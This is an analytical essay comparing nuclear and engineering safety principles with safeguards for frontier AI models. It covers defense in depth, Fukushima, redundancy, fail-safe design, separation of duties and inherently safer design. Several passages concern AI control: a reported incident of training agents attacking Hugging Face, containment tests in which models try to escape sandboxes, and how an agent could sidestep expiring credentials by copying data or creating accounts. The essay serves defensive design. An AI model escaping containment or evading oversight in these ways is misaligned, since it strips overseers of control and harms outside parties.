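OpenAI limited the guidelines to reinforcement learning and left out deployment, which partly explains the gaps. But a model can also harm outsiders during training, as when OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. The nuclear advisers argued that defense in depth requires off-site emergency plans even if engineers expect the earlier levels to work. Public authorities carry out those plans on the advice of the plant's operator and regulator, and everyone involved rehearses them periodically. An AI developer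 could not provide Level 5 alone, because it has no authority over a city's hospitals or power supply.

The gap in emergency planning is not new. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* examined the voluntary commitments that leading AI companies made in July 2023 and found that they could include more on monitoring and incident response after deployment. It also found that they included too little on reviews before deployment and on governance that encourages a culture of risk management.

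In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described a wider set of protections, covering internal and external deployment as well as training. It organizes them into four layers, including alignment, sandboxing and monitoring. OpenAI now considers it responsible to train frontier models without live internet access. It places each model in a sandbox inside a virtual machine and cuts the whole group of computers off from the internet. These barriers are nested, much like a reactor's fuel, cladding and containment. That month, OpenAI's *Safety* news page also listed a tool called Control Room as "a new way to track and stop AI workloads", which would put it at Levels 2 and 3.

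OpenAI asks at each stage whether "the combined protections are sufficient". During training, when it is less sure of a model's alignment, it relies more on sandboxing and monitoring. A reactor operator has less freedom to rely on some defenses in place of others, because all of them should normally be available while the plant is producing power. OpenAI may have no alternative while nobody can verify a model's alignment in training. But its rule allows a developer to argue that a strong layer makes up for a weak one, and a developer under pressure to finish a training run has a reason to accept that argument.

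### What AI has in place of physics, planned accidents and failure targets

The table shows that nuclear and AI safeguards have similar purposes, but it does not show that AI safeguards can be checked as thoroughly. Nuclear engineers can calculate how much pressure a broken pipe will put on the containment, then build the containment to withstand that pressure with very little leakage. AI developers have no equivalent calculation. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) explains that developers lack a complete blueprint of a model's internal logic, because training produces that logic by fitting huge numbers of values to data. Developers rely on tests instead, but laboratory tests cannot establish with certainty how a model will behave elsewhere.

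Reactor designers also plan for a list of accidents, each of which represents a group of similar events. The list includes a broken coolant pipe, a broken steam line and the unintended withdrawal of a control rod. AI companies mostly use capability thresholds instead, such as the "High" and "Critical" levels in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. Companies define these thresholds by what a model could do, without specifying a failure that the safeguards must withstand.

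OpenAI's containment tests are a closer match. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models try to reach the live internet, escape security boundaries, or contact agents they should be isolated from. A developer could treat these attempts as design-basis accidents and require its containment to withstand them all. But while the danger from a broken pipe stays the same, each new generation of models may be better at escaping, so a sandbox that passed a test with earlier models may fail with newer ones.

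Numerical failure targets are harder still to apply to AI. The IAEA's advisers note that such targets are easier to check when the levels are independent. Three independent levels that each fail once in a hundred times would all fail together once in a million. Testers can observe a one-in-a-hundred failure rate but could hardly run enough tests to confirm a one-in-a-million rate. This advantage would be lost if the levels shared a cause of failure.

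OpenAI's framework uses a verbal standard instead of the numerical one a reactor would have. The company promises not to deploy a model at the "High" threshold until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. Touzet and colleagues add that most published attempts to estimate AI risk measure only capabilities, which they regard as an input to a risk estimate rather than the estimate itself. A capability score omits factors such as how attackers would behave and which targets they would choose.

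Borrowing the nuclear industry's numerical methods would not fully solve this problem. INSAG-10 lists aspects of safety that these methods handle poorly: plant organization, safety culture, common causes of failure, the reliability of software, some human errors, and hazards such as floods. AI safeguards consist largely of software, and organizations under commercial pressure run them, so the methods would handle poorly the factors that AI developers most need to assess.

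The advisers recommend limiting the influence of these factors through design, with wide margins and physical separation between systems. Designing an AI system that way would require the blueprint that developers lack. Touzet and colleagues reach a similar conclusion and call for research into AI systems whose safety people can verify.

Reactor accidents and AI failures also differ in speed. Most reactor accidents develop fairly slowly, partly because a large plant takes time to heat up, so staff can often diagnose the problem and repair a failed system. An AI agent has no comparable delay and may do its damage before the person on call understands the alert. Automatic pauses are therefore more important for AI, and Level 4 plans that rely on people making decisions during the accident are less useful.

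Reactor design does offer a parallel for an AI system that tries to defeat its monitors and its sandbox together. If the steel vessel around the core suddenly burst, there might be no independent levels of defense left, so designers concentrate on making a burst very unlikely through their choice of materials and site, regular inspections and extra margins. By the same reasoning, a developer that could not contain such an AI system should put most of its effort into not creating one.

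These objections limit what we can conclude about AI from the levels, but AI developers can still use them as a checklist. The levels describe purposes, which people can pursue with very different equipment. The IAEA's advisers themselves extended them to small modular reactors in *Application of the Principle of Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (2024). With the checklist, developers can easily notice when a proposal has several measures for preventing and detecting trouble but none for a model that has already escaped.

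### Fukushima: one flood and several levels

On March 11, 2011, an earthquake cut the outside power lines to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. The running reactors shut down automatically, but nuclear fuel keeps producing heat long after shutdown, and the plant needed electricity to cool it. A tsunami then flooded the emergency generators and several backup batteries.

That one flood defeated several levels. The design had not allowed for such a large wave, so Level 1 had already failed. Without power, most of the cooling systems at Level 3 stopped, and operators at Level 4 had to work in the dark with few working instruments. The earthquake and tsunami also hampered the emergency response outside the plant. The fuel in three reactors overheated and damaged the barriers around it.

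The IAEA's advisers had warned 15 years earlier that a flood could both cause an accident and disable the means of dealing with it. But they also gave a severe flood as an example of an event so unlikely that the original designs of existing plants had not explicitly addressed it. Plants were supposed to deal with such events at Level 4, which a flood could also disable.

*Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* argues that the plant's owner should have waterproofed some of the power sources or moved them to higher ground. The engineering firm SGH, in *Evaluation of Design Robustness of Nuclear Installations Against External Hazards* (2024), lists lessons that the IAEA has since built into its design standard. Levels should be independent, and plants need margins against natural hazards larger than those they were designed for. Designers should also avoid cliff-edge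 effects, in which a slightly larger hazard causes far more damage. A flood wall has a cliff edge at its top, and a sandbox may have one too if it holds every model up to a certain level of skill but fails completely against a slightly better one.

The accident also shows the limits of shutdown as a safeguard. According to the cybersecurity paper, layered defense suits nuclear plants partly because operators can return a plant to a safe state by shutting it down. At Fukushima, the automatic shutdown worked, but the fuel still melted. Pausing an AI training run has a similar limit, since it cannot recall messages the model has already sent or undo changes the model has made to other people's computers.

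Some nuclear engineers saw the accident as support for the five levels. Veneau, Ferrier and Barbaud (2017), in *Views on Defence in Depth Implementation*, write that it raised many safety questions but "confirmed the merits" of defense in depth. They worked for EDF, which runs France's reactors, so they had an interest in that conclusion. The conclusion is still reasonable, because a plant with generators protected from flooding might have survived, but it doesn't explain why the generators were still in a place that could flood.

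### Institutions as layers

The IAEA's advisers took up that question in *Ensuring Robust National Nuclear Safety Systems* (INSAG-27, 2017), which drew on two official inquiries into the Fukushima Daiichi accident. The IAEA director general's 2015 report found that organizations in Japan had assumed their nuclear plants were safe, so staff tended not to challenge the level of safety and improvements were slow. An independent commission of Japan's parliament concluded that the root causes were cultural and institutional.

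According to INSAG-27, the plant's design had deficiencies, and nobody inside the industry challenged it strongly enough. There were also failures to act on outside reviewers' advice. The regulator did not challenge the industry enough either, and its system had deficiencies even though an international team had reviewed it in 2007. Both the operator and the government were poorly prepared for an emergency.

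In Reason's terms, the shared assumption was a latent condition. People believed the layers were strong, so they were slow to repair them. Reason had described executives' confidence in existing safeguards, and here that confidence had spread to the regulator and other organizations.

The IAEA's advisers responded by applying layered defense to institutions, which they call "institutional strength in depth". A country needs a strong nuclear industry, a strong regulator, and strong outside stakeholders, including workers, the public and parliament. Each should be independent of the others but open to their questions. If the industry neglects safety, the regulator can stop its operations, and if the regulator neglects it too, stakeholders can apply political pressure. The government is responsible for the whole arrangement.

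The industry's own four layers are, in order, the company that runs the plant, other nuclear companies in the country, reviewers from the international industry, and reviewers from bodies such as the IAEA. Within the company, a safety team should be independent of the managers who run the plant and should report separately to the chief executive. The board should put nuclear safety ahead of profits and the share price. INSAG-27 also describes an organizational version of common-cause failure, with groupthink and poor leadership as examples.

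Separate institutions are not necessarily independent, however. Japan already had an operator, a regulator and visits from international reviewers, but belief in the plants' safety was widespread. The programmers in Knight and Leveson's experiment worked separately but still made some of the same mistakes. INSAG-27 describes signs of a healthy organization, such as staff who routinely raise concerns, but no way to measure how far a regulator shares the industry's assumptions.

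AI proposals include some of the same institutional layers. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. The committee resembles the active board in INSAG-27. The advisory group is a weaker match because it consists of company leaders, whereas INSAG wants safety oversight from people outside the management chain. In November 2026, OpenAI wrote only that the company's decisions "may be reviewed" with the group.

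Governments provide a layer outside the company. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Touzet and colleagues outline a system in which regulators require developers to model their risks, independent experts audit those risk models, and regulators compare the results with limits set in advance. The system divides responsibility much as INSAG-27 does, though they present it as one option and leave the choice to policymakers.

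These similarities don't prove that AI writers borrowed from INSAG-27, since boards and auditors are common in many industries. INSAG-27's distinctive idea is that institutions can fail together for a shared reason, as safety systems can. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* comes close to this idea but doesn't state it. A footnote cites Reason for the view that several "latent failures" lie behind each active failure, but doesn't say who creates them. The paper's passage on Fukushima, written six years after INSAG-27, is about power supplies. Elsewhere, the paper calls for better governance at AI companies, but it doesn't connect that advice to the flooded generators.

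## Redundancy, fail-safe design, loose coupling and separation of duties

In AI safety, defense in depth usually appears as one item on a list of safe-design principles. Hendrycks and colleagues list five for AI laboratories, with a line on each: defense in depth, redundancy, loose coupling, separation of duties and fail-safe design. AI Safety Book's *Safe Design Principles*, a page from the website of Hendrycks's later textbook, lists eight. It adds least privilege, transparency, negative feedback and antifragility, and drops loose coupling, which appears only in a review question as the reason a driver should stay well back from the car in front.

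Each of these principles fails under some conditions, several of which engineers and security researchers had found before anyone applied the principles to AI.

### Older lists in security and engineering

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) set out eight design principles for keeping people out of data they had no right to see. Separation of duties closely matches their principle of separation of privilege, and least privilege has kept its name. They credited E. Glaser with suggesting fail-safe defaults in 1965 and R. Needham with pointing out in 1973 that computers could use the two-key rule. *Principles* (Levchenko, 2017), a lecture for a computer security course, still showed students the original page.

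Saltzer and Schroeder's eight design principles have not lasted equally well. Smith (2012) writes in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* that separation of privilege and least privilege became staples of security practice, while simplicity and complete mediation (checking every access to every object) "failed to thrive". Hendrycks's textbook list includes the first two but not the others. The loss of simplicity matters because redundancy and defense in depth add parts to a system, whereas Saltzer and Schroeder wanted designs small enough for people to inspect line by line.

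In engineering, *Safe Design* (Hansson, 2006) names four practices that many fields share: inherently safe design, safety factors (such as building a bridge to carry twice its heaviest expected load), negative feedback and multiple independent barriers. *Principles of engineering safety* (Möller and Hansson, 2008) collects 24 principles and sorts them into inherently safe design, safety reserves, safe fail and procedural safeguards. Hansson recommends first removing the hazard itself, a step that neither AI list includes.

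The table pairs each principle on the AI lists with its closest older counterpart. The resemblance doesn't prove that Hendrycks took the principle from the older source.

| Principle | Older relative | Example with machines | Example with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense in depth | Multiple independent barriers (Hansson) | Watertight compartments and lifeboats | Safety culture as one of the layers |
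| Redundancy | Backup parts in reliability engineering | A handbrake as well as a foot brake | Opinions from several doctors |
| Fail-safe design | Safe fail (Möller and Hansson); fail-safe defaults (Saltzer and Schroeder) | Elevator brakes | None on either AI list |
| Loose coupling | Charles Perrow's theory of accidents | Storage tanks between two stages of production | University departments |
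| Separation of duties | Separation of privilege (Saltzer and Schroeder) | Two programs that hold different keys | Two people for a nuclear launch |
| Least privilege | Least privilege (Saltzer and Schroeder) | A program that can read files but not change them | Locked chemical cupboards |
| Negative feedback | Negative feedback (Hansson) | A safety valve on a steam boiler | None on either AI list |
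| Transparency | Open design (Saltzer and Schroeder), loosely | An autopilot that pilots know how to override | None on either AI list |
| Antifragility, or growing stronger after failures | None in these works | An AI system that keeps learning after release | A company that reorganizes after an accident |

Fail-safe design and negative feedback mainly concern machines, and transparency concerns what operators know about a machine. Separation of duties and least privilege apply to organizations as much as to machines. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that programs, organizations or individuals could hold the two keys. The other principles began with equipment and were later extended to staff and companies, where they often work differently.

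### Redundancy and the dangers of a spare

Like Drouin, Hansson values extra barriers as protection against what designers don't know. He imagines a shipbuilder with a convincing plan for an unsinkable ship. A risk analysis puts the chance of sinking so low that lifeboats would cost more than a billion dollars per life they could be expected to save. Hansson thinks a good engineer should fit the lifeboats anyway, because the analysis may be wrong. The *Titanic* had lifeboats for only about half the people aboard because its owners trusted the compartments in its hull.

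This reasoning suits AI, where most estimates of risk are poor, but a designer can't use it to decide when to stop adding safeguards. An extra safeguard can also cause an accident. In 1915 the *Eastland*, an already top-heavy excursion steamer, rolled over at its dock in Chicago soon after its owners added lifeboats and rafts. The extra weight probably contributed to the capsizing, which killed more than 800 people.

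After the September 2001 attacks, many officials wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. In that period, Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, argued that redundancy in general can backfire in three ways: an extra part can disable the others, people can each leave the work to others, and the added safety can encourage risk-taking.

Jet engines illustrate how an extra part can disable the others. A spare engine can keep an airliner flying when another fails, but it can also explode or catch fire and destroy the aircraft. In extracts that Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reprints, Sagan assumes that 40 percent of engine failures spread in this way. If each engine fails with probability q, a share k of failures spreads, and one working engine is enough to fly, the probability of losing an aircraft with n engines is

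1 − (1 − kq)^n + ((1 − k)q)^n

The first two terms together give the chance that at least one engine fails in the way that destroys the rest. The last gives the chance that all the engines fail separately. With q at 1 in 10, which is far too high for a real engine but keeps the numbers readable, the results are:

| Engines | 40% of failures spread | 1% of failures spread |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 10.0% |
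| 2 | 8.2% | 1.2% |
| 3 | 11.5% | 0.40% |
| 4 | 15.1% | 0.41% |

Extra layers never reduce safety in the beta-factor model, but here each engine adds its own risk of fire, so beyond some number, adding engines makes the aircraft less safe. Boeing used a similar analysis to conclude that its 777 would be safer with two engines than with three or more.

Designers can also misjudge k. In 1989 the tail engine of a DC-10 broke apart over Iowa, and the debris disabled all three hydraulic systems, even though each had its own pumps, fluid and power sources. The aviation industry had considered a triple failure impossible, so the crew had no training for it.

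For AI safeguards, k depends largely on the safeguard's access. A monitor that can only read an agent's actions and raise an alarm will do limited damage if it fails. A monitor that holds passwords for every system it watches, and can approve or cancel any job, gives an attacker another account to steal. Adding five such monitors may make some misbehavior easier to catch but also make a break-in more likely.

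Hendrycks's textbook also proposes redundancy inside a model. In a "moral parliament", simulated representatives of different moral theories negotiate and vote on what an AI agent should do, so that no single theory decides an extreme case. But if the same model plays every representative, one factual error could mislead them all.

Sagan's second problem, which he calls social shirking, arises only with people. Guards may take less care because they know other guards are on duty. Suppose one employee reviews an AI model's alerts and catches 90 percent of the real dangers. If a second employee were equally careful and their mistakes were independent, together they would miss only 1 percent. But if each relaxed and caught only 60 percent, together they would miss 16 percent, more than the 10 percent that one careful reviewer would miss. If both are equally careful, adding the second reviewer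 helps only when each catches more than about 68 percent. A single reviewer who trusts an automatic filter could relax in the same way.

Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, agreed with Sagan that it is wrong to treat guards as technical components that don't affect each other. He added that the problem arises almost anywhere someone must decide how many people to assign to a safety-critical task.

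Sagan's third problem, overcompensation, is the most relevant to managers. Two rubber O-rings, one behind the other, sealed a joint in each of the space shuttle Challenger's rocket boosters. On the night before the launch, engineers warned that cold weather could stiffen the first ring. Four senior managers at Thiokol, the boosters' manufacturer, had supported a delay but changed their minds when a NASA official reminded them of the second ring, which the cold also affected.

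Sagan prefers this explanation to the view that schedule pressure made officials break safety rules, because the officials discussed the cold and followed the rules. His explanation also differs from the "launch culture" one that Hendrycks and colleagues give, but the two may be compatible. Sagan's evidence shows what reassured the managers, and schedule pressure could still explain why they wanted reassurance. AI executives face a similar temptation if they can justify releasing a more dangerous model by pointing to a second filter that nobody has tested under the same conditions.

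The evidence for the three problems is uneven. In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) simulated a simple security system as its owners added guards. Shared failures made the system worse. Shirking wasted guards and aggravated the shared failures, but overcompensation did not make the system backfire. These results depend on how the simulation represents guards, so they test whether Sagan's reasoning is consistent more than how real guards behave. Overcompensation plausibly mattered in one real case, the Challenger disaster.

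### Safe states for agents and services

A fail-safe design leaves a system in its least harmful state when something breaks. In an elevator, tension in the cables holds the brakes open. If the cables snap, the brakes clamp onto the rails without anyone having to detect the failure. Lecture notes on safety engineering from MIT OpenCourseWare call such safeguards passive. An active safeguard has to detect a danger and then correct it, so it fails if the detector does. Passive safeguards restrict the designer more and are not always feasible.

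The AI fail-safes that Hendrycks suggests in his textbook are active. One would stop an agent when its confidence in a decision fell too low, and another is a kill switch that shuts off every copy of a system. The confidence check would fail if the agent were overconfident, and the kill switch works only if someone recognizes the danger and reaches the switch in time.

The dead man's handle on a train, which Hansson cites as an example of negative feedback, is more like the elevator brake. The train stops unless the driver keeps hold of the handle. Similarly, an AI agent's password could expire every ten minutes unless a person renewed it. If the supervisor fell asleep or the alarm broke, the agent would lose its access. An agent could get around this by copying the data or creating another account before the password expired, so the expiry would have to cover anything the agent had set up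 for itself.

Saltzer and Schroeder applied a similar idea to permissions. Under their principle of fail-safe defaults, nobody has access to anything without explicit permission. If an AI agent may use only the tools on an approved list and someone forgets a tool it needs, the agent can't finish its work and users complain. If the company lists forbidden tools instead, a tool left off the list stays available and nobody complains, so the mistake may last for years as what Reason calls a latent condition.

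Fail-safe design assumes that the designer knows which state is safe. For an elevator, it is standing still. The safe state of an AI agent can change from one minute to the next. For example, an agent might move a clinic's patient records to a new database, delete the old ones and direct the staff to the new system. If it stops while copying, the old records are intact. If it stops during the deletion, each database may hold part of the records, and a doctor may miss a patient's allergy.

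A designer can sometimes create a safe state by changing the order of the work. The agent could leave the old records unchanged until a person had checked the new ones, so that the clinic could return to the old database until then. This is harder when the steps cannot be undone, as with payments, emails and laboratory orders. An agent that has already told half of a hospital's patients to stop taking a drug cannot stop safely, so the designer would have to require approval before the first message.

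Stopping an AI system can also harm people who depend on it. If the system dispatches a city's ambulances, switching it off is safe only if human dispatchers can take over, with maps, telephones and recent practice. If the city dismisses its dispatchers to save money, the system no longer has a safe state, even though its kill switch still works.

Government guidance tends not to specify which state is safe. *Statement 11*, the Australian government's guidance for agencies that build AI systems, includes automatic recovery to a safe state, transfer of control and manual override. It also calls for a system that can "disengage safely as per requirements". Someone in the agency has to write those requirements, and so decide in advance whose safety to protect.

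After the September 2001 attacks, airlines fitted cockpit doors designed to keep hijackers out. In 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot who was alone in the cockpit locked the captain out and flew the aircraft into the French Alps, killing all 150 people aboard. The door worked as designed, but its designers had assumed that the danger would come from the cabin. European regulators responded by recommending that two authorized people stay in the cockpit at all times, which is a form of separation of duties. Similarly, a lock on an AI model's controls may keep out both a thief and the only person who could stop a reckless insider.

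### Perrow's two dimensions and many agents

The idea of loose coupling comes from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who studied the Three Mile Island accident and concluded in *Normal Accidents* that some systems will have accidents however well people run them. He classified systems by their interactions and their coupling. Interactions are linear if parts affect each other in an expected and visible order, and complex if they do so in ways operators cannot predict or see. At Three Mile Island, for example, a maintenance tag covered the lights that would have shown operators that a valve was closed. Coupling is tight if trouble in one part spreads quickly and there is little slack to stop it.

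| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Loose coupling | Most manufacturing, the post office | Universities, research firms |
| Tight coupling | Dams, railways | Nuclear plants, chemical plants |

Perrow thought accidents were inevitable in systems that combine complex interactions with tight coupling, because these systems need to be managed in two conflicting ways. Operators need freedom to work out what is happening when interactions are complex, but tight coupling leaves them no time for this, so they must follow orders set in advance. He also argued that adding safety devices can make such a system more complex, and so more prone to the accidents they are supposed to prevent.

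Researchers who study high-reliability organizations dispute that accidents are inevitable, citing aircraft carriers and air traffic control as evidence. But as Hendrycks's textbook points out, the organizations they studied know their own processes almost completely and have changed them little for decades. Neither is true of AI companies. Perrow's scheme also has a weakness, because complexity and coupling have no agreed units. If an analyst classifies a system as complex and tightly coupled after an accident, it is hard to prove the analyst wrong.

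A single chatbot that answers one person's questions is fairly loosely coupled, but many agents working together can be more tightly coupled. Ten agents that can all exchange messages form 45 pairs, and a hundred form 4,950, so nobody can examine every possible interaction. Agents can also affect each other without exchanging messages, through a shared tool, database, password or underlying model.

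Suppose a wholesaler uses a hundred agents to buy stock, and all read prices from the same data supplier. One morning the supplier lists a product at a tenth of its real price. A human buyer might find this odd and call someone. The agents place a hundred large orders within seconds, other companies' agents notice the sudden demand and order as well, and the wholesaler has spent its cash before any person checks. The error was small, and an hour's delay would have made it easy to correct.

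Hendrycks and colleagues define loose coupling as decentralizing a system's components so that a malfunction is less likely to cascade. The wholesaler's agents already made their own decisions, so decentralizing would not have helped. Their coupling came from the price data and the speed of their orders. The company could loosen it with a second source of prices, a daily spending limit for each agent and a delay on unusual purchases. All three would cost money or lose some good deals, so a manager who sees several quiet months may remove them as waste, which would make the system tightly coupled again.

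Loose coupling can also conflict with other safe-design principles. A kill switch that stops every copy of a model works only because every copy responds to the same command, so a mistaken command or a stolen password could stop them all. If the copies were separate enough to survive such a mistake, some might keep running when their owner needed to stop them. A central monitor has a similar problem. One response is to let the monitor stop agents but not give them new instructions, since an unwanted pause usually does less harm than an unwanted action. This would be wrong for the ambulance service, where a pause could do more harm.

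### Two keys and three lines

Separation of duties divides a critical action so that no person or system can complete it alone. Saltzer and Schroeder gave the examples of a bank's safe-deposit box, which needs two keys, and a nuclear weapon, which fires only if two people give the correct command. Once different people hold the keys, they wrote, "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust" is enough to defeat the protection.

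Least privilege supports this arrangement. In an example from Hendrycks's textbook, a laboratory keeps two chemicals in separate cupboards, each with its own keeper, because they explode when mixed. If the cupboards are unlocked, one person can still take both. Saltzer and Schroeder noted that least privilege also makes misuse of a privilege easier to investigate, because fewer programs have that privilege and need to be examined. Hendrycks suggests denying AI models internet access and high-level access to confidential information when their tasks don't require it.

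Limiting an AI agent's access is difficult because nobody may know what a task requires until the agent has begun. An employee who asks an agent to "fix the billing problem" can't tell in advance which files it will need. The easiest solution is to give it access to everything, and a company has little reason to withdraw that access afterwards if nothing has gone wrong.

Developers can also separate duties between AI systems. Hendrycks's textbook suggests using several specialized models instead of one general model, so that none of them can carry out a whole process alone. A cheaper method is to have one copy of a model propose an action and another copy approve it. But the second copy is a weak independent check, because text that tricks the first into a harmful action may well trick the second. Kim and colleagues found that even models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

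The second copy can still catch careless mistakes, particularly if it sees different information or is told to look for faults. It would be much less useful if the model had learned to deceive its developers, because both copies would have learned the same thing. A developer concerned about deception would do better to check the model with a different kind of model, a simple program that enforces fixed limits, or a person.

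Two people who must both approve a decision may not be independent. If an executive whose bonus depends on a product launch appoints the other approver, the executive effectively controls both approvals. In the story by Hendrycks and colleagues, the company still has two signatures after the more agreeable risk officer takes over, but the second is effectively no longer an independent check.

*Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2023) applies a more elaborate division of duties that is common in banking and other industries. The first line is the researchers and product teams who create the risks and have to manage them. The second is the risk and compliance staff who advise and challenge the first. The third is an internal audit team that checks both and reports to the board. Schuett argues that this division could reveal risks nobody is responsible for and give the board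 information that doesn't come only from management.

These lines of defense divide responsibility for the barriers and, despite their name, are quite unlike the successive barriers of a reactor. They are closer to Reason's decision makers and line managers than to his defenses. For example, an audit team could discover that a filter is weak because its engineers had three days to build it, and could report who set the deadline.

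In 2013 the UK's Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards concluded that the three lines of defence had given banks a misplaced sense of security, partly because risk, compliance and audit staff lacked the standing to challenge front-line staff. This resembles the shirking and overcompensation that Sagan described among guards, but it involves whole departments. To be effective, the second line needs the authority to delay a profitable product as well as a clearly defined role.

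Outside evaluators could hold an approval power that a company's executives don't control. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies host embedded third-party evaluators, and he committed Anthropic to doing so. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman pledged the same for OpenAI. These were voluntary promises by the companies that would be evaluated.

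Whether such evaluators separate any duties depends on their powers. Evaluators who can only advise the company's leaders inform a decision that the same people still make. If evaluators can publish their findings without permission, leaders who ignore a warning risk embarrassment. Evaluators would hold a second key in Saltzer and Schroeder's sense only if the company needed their consent before a release. They would also need protection from the company's influence over their pay, access and replacement, and some distance from colleagues whose assumptions they might come to share.

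## Removing the hazard: the hierarchy of controls and inherently safer design

Requiring a second person's approval can stop a company from releasing a dangerous AI model, but the model still exists. Someone may steal it, or a later executive may drop the requirement. Redundancy, fail-safe design, loose coupling and separation of duties all guard against a hazard without removing it. Safety engineers prefer to first ask whether they need the hazard at all.

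Reason's best-known drawing starts after someone has decided to have the hazard, with an arrow already running from "Hazards" to "Losses". It shows viewers slices they could improve but gives them no reason to ask who made that decision, though it was usually designers and managers who made it too.

### Five ranks and a pan of oil

The hierarchy of controls ranks safety measures, putting removing a hazard above guarding against it. NIOSH, the American government's institute for workplace safety, lists five ranks in its guidance *Hierarchy of Controls*, from most to least effective. The kitchen fire at the start of Reason's story can illustrate all five.

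- Elimination removes the hazard at its source. The tenant makes a salad, so there is no hot oil.
- Substitution replaces the hazard with something safer. The tenant bakes potatoes instead of frying them.
- Engineering controls keep the hazard away from people. An electric fryer switches itself off before the oil gets hot enough to burn.
- Administrative controls change how people work. The landlord forbids tenants to leave a hot pan.
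- Personal protective equipment shields whoever is exposed. The tenant wears oven gloves.

The salad is safe whatever the tenant does when the doorbell rings, and the fryer is safe if its switch works. The landlord's rule fails if the tenant runs downstairs, and the gloves don't help once the tenant has left. NIOSH ranks the measures on similar grounds. The top three work without much human action, while rules and protective equipment need constant effort from workers and their supervisors.

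An international safety standard, ISO/IEC Guide 51, has a shorter ranking: safe design, then guards, then instructions. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) explains that this ranking assumes a product's own characteristics will probably keep protecting people, whereas guards can fail and users may ignore instructions.

NIOSH notes that elimination and substitution can be the hardest measures to add to an existing process but the simplest and cheapest at the design stage. The people best placed to use these measures are therefore the designers and executives whose early decisions Reason wanted investigators to examine.

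### What a plant doesn't have

In 1974 an explosion destroyed a chemical plant at Flixborough in England. The explosion prompted the chemical engineer Trevor Kletz to give a 1978 lecture called "What You Don't Have Can't Leak", according to the American Institute of Chemical Engineers article *Apply Inherently Safer Design Concepts to Existing Facilities*. Kletz's *Inherently Safer Plants* explains that the plant held a large stock of hot, flammable liquid under pressure because the process converted only a small part of its raw material on each pass and had to recycle the rest.

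Kletz called his approach inherently safer design, which means removing or shrinking a hazard instead of adding protection around it. The idea seems obvious, but Chemical Processing's *Bhopal Leaves a Lasting Legacy* reports that neither the official inquiry into Flixborough nor most commentators thought of it.

Ten years later, a pesticide plant at Bhopal in India released more than 40 tons of toxic methyl isocyanate, according to the National Research Council's *The Use and Storage of Methyl Isocyanate (MIC) at Bayer CropScience* (2012). The chemical was an intermediate that the plant made in one step and consumed in the next, so storing it was convenient but not essential. Chemical Processing estimates that if the plant had used the chemical as fast as it made it, the worst leak would have been a few kilograms from a broken pipe. An investigator could examine every safeguard around the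 storage tank without asking why the plant kept so much of the chemical.

Engineers now usually list four strategies for inherently safer design. The first three examples in the table come from Hendershot's *Inherently Safer Design* (2004), and the last comes from Kletz.

| Strategy | What the designer changes | Chemical example |
|---|---|---|
| Minimize | The amount of hazardous material or energy | A company that had stored many tons of toxic phosgene began making it only when the next process needed it |
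| Substitute | The material or the reaction | A swimming pool uses a solid disinfectant instead of cylinders of chlorine gas |
| Moderate | The form of the material or its conditions | A plant replaces pure ammonia with a 28 percent solution, so a dangerous cloud from a leak travels as little as a tenth as far |
| Simplify | The opportunities for error | Engineers move one of two valves that were on different floors, so that two people no longer have to coordinate |

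The last example conflicts with separation of duties, because Kletz wanted one person to operate the valves so that two people couldn't misunderstand each other. The better choice depends on whether the designer worries more about a dishonest operator or a misunderstanding between operators.

Substitution can also introduce a new hazard. Early refrigerators used toxic chemicals such as ammonia and sulfur dioxide. In the 1930s manufacturers switched to chlorofluorocarbons, which removed that danger but later turned out to damage the environment. Hendershot concludes that a design can be inherently safer only with respect to a particular hazard, so engineers have to check each hazard separately.

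### Early versions in machine learning

Kush Varshney, a researcher at IBM, brought inherently safe design into machine learning with *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (2016), several years before today's general-purpose models. The paper dealt with models that help make serious decisions, such as medical diagnoses and prison sentences. The hazard was that a model might learn an accidental pattern in its training data. For example, it might learn that scans from one machine usually show very sick patients, because the hospital that supplied the data kept that machine in intensive care. In another hospital, relying on the same rule could lead doctors to send sick patients home.

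Varshney suggested two ways to exclude the hazard. Developers could use only models simple enough for people to interpret, so that someone would notice an odd rule, or they could leave out any feature that doesn't cause the outcome. He accepted that either might make the model less accurate on ordinary test data. *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (2016) adds that explaining a complex model afterwards doesn't count as inherently safe design, because the explanation isn't the rule the model uses.

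By that standard, no frontier model is inherently safe, because nobody can read its decision rules. In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe (2022) applied Nancy Leveson's work on system safety to diagnosing and eliminating AI hazards, and argued for controls on institutions as well as on technology.

### One model's knowledge of pathogens

As a test case, the table applies the five ranks to a general-purpose frontier AI model with enough knowledge of pathogens to help someone start an epidemic. The pairings are an interpretation, since NIOSH wrote its hierarchy for workplaces.

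| Rank | Possible measure | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Elimination | The company doesn't build a model with this ability | Another company builds one |
| Substitution | The company trains a model on data without the dangerous material | A user supplies the missing material |
| Engineering controls | Filters block dangerous questions and answers, and the model runs only on the company's computers | An attacker finds wording that the filters miss |
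| Administrative controls | The company checks who may use advanced biology features and trains staff to review alerts | A reviewer is tired, or a manager grants an exception |
| Protective equipment | Governments stockpile masks and vaccines | Supplies run out, or people don't use them |

Companies and governments can use several levels of the hierarchy of controls together, as chemical plants usually do. The hierarchy only gives the order in which to consider them.

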